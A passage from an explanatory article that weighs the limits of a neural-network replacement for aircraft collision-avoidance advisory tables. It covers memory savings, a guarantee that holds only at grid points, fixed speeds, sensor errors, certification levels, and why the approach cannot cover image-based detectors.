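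The experiment gives better evidence that the guarantee works than that the network saves enough memory to be worth using. The researchers compare their results with the 4 gigabytes or more that the much larger ACAS X tables need. But for these simplified systems, a plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take only about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the safety nets take. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB.

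The guarantee also covers only the grid points. In the system for turns, neighbouring angles are 9 degrees apart, so an aircraft at a bearing of 4 degrees gets the advice for one straight ahead. The original tables instead blend the values of neighbouring points. An earlier version of the safety net covered the space between points, but only for fixed speeds and a single moment in the encounter. The new system for turns also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, whereas the real standard allows up to 600 knots. A full system for turns would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 54,000 here.

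Even a perfect copy of the table can give bad advice if the table is wrong or a sensor reports the wrong distance. The first edition of the joint standard also won't cover functions that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B, even if their designers have checked every grid point.

A safety net can't protect a runway or traffic detector in this way, because someone would have to list every possible image and the right answer for each. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are about 10²⁴¹ possible greyscale images.
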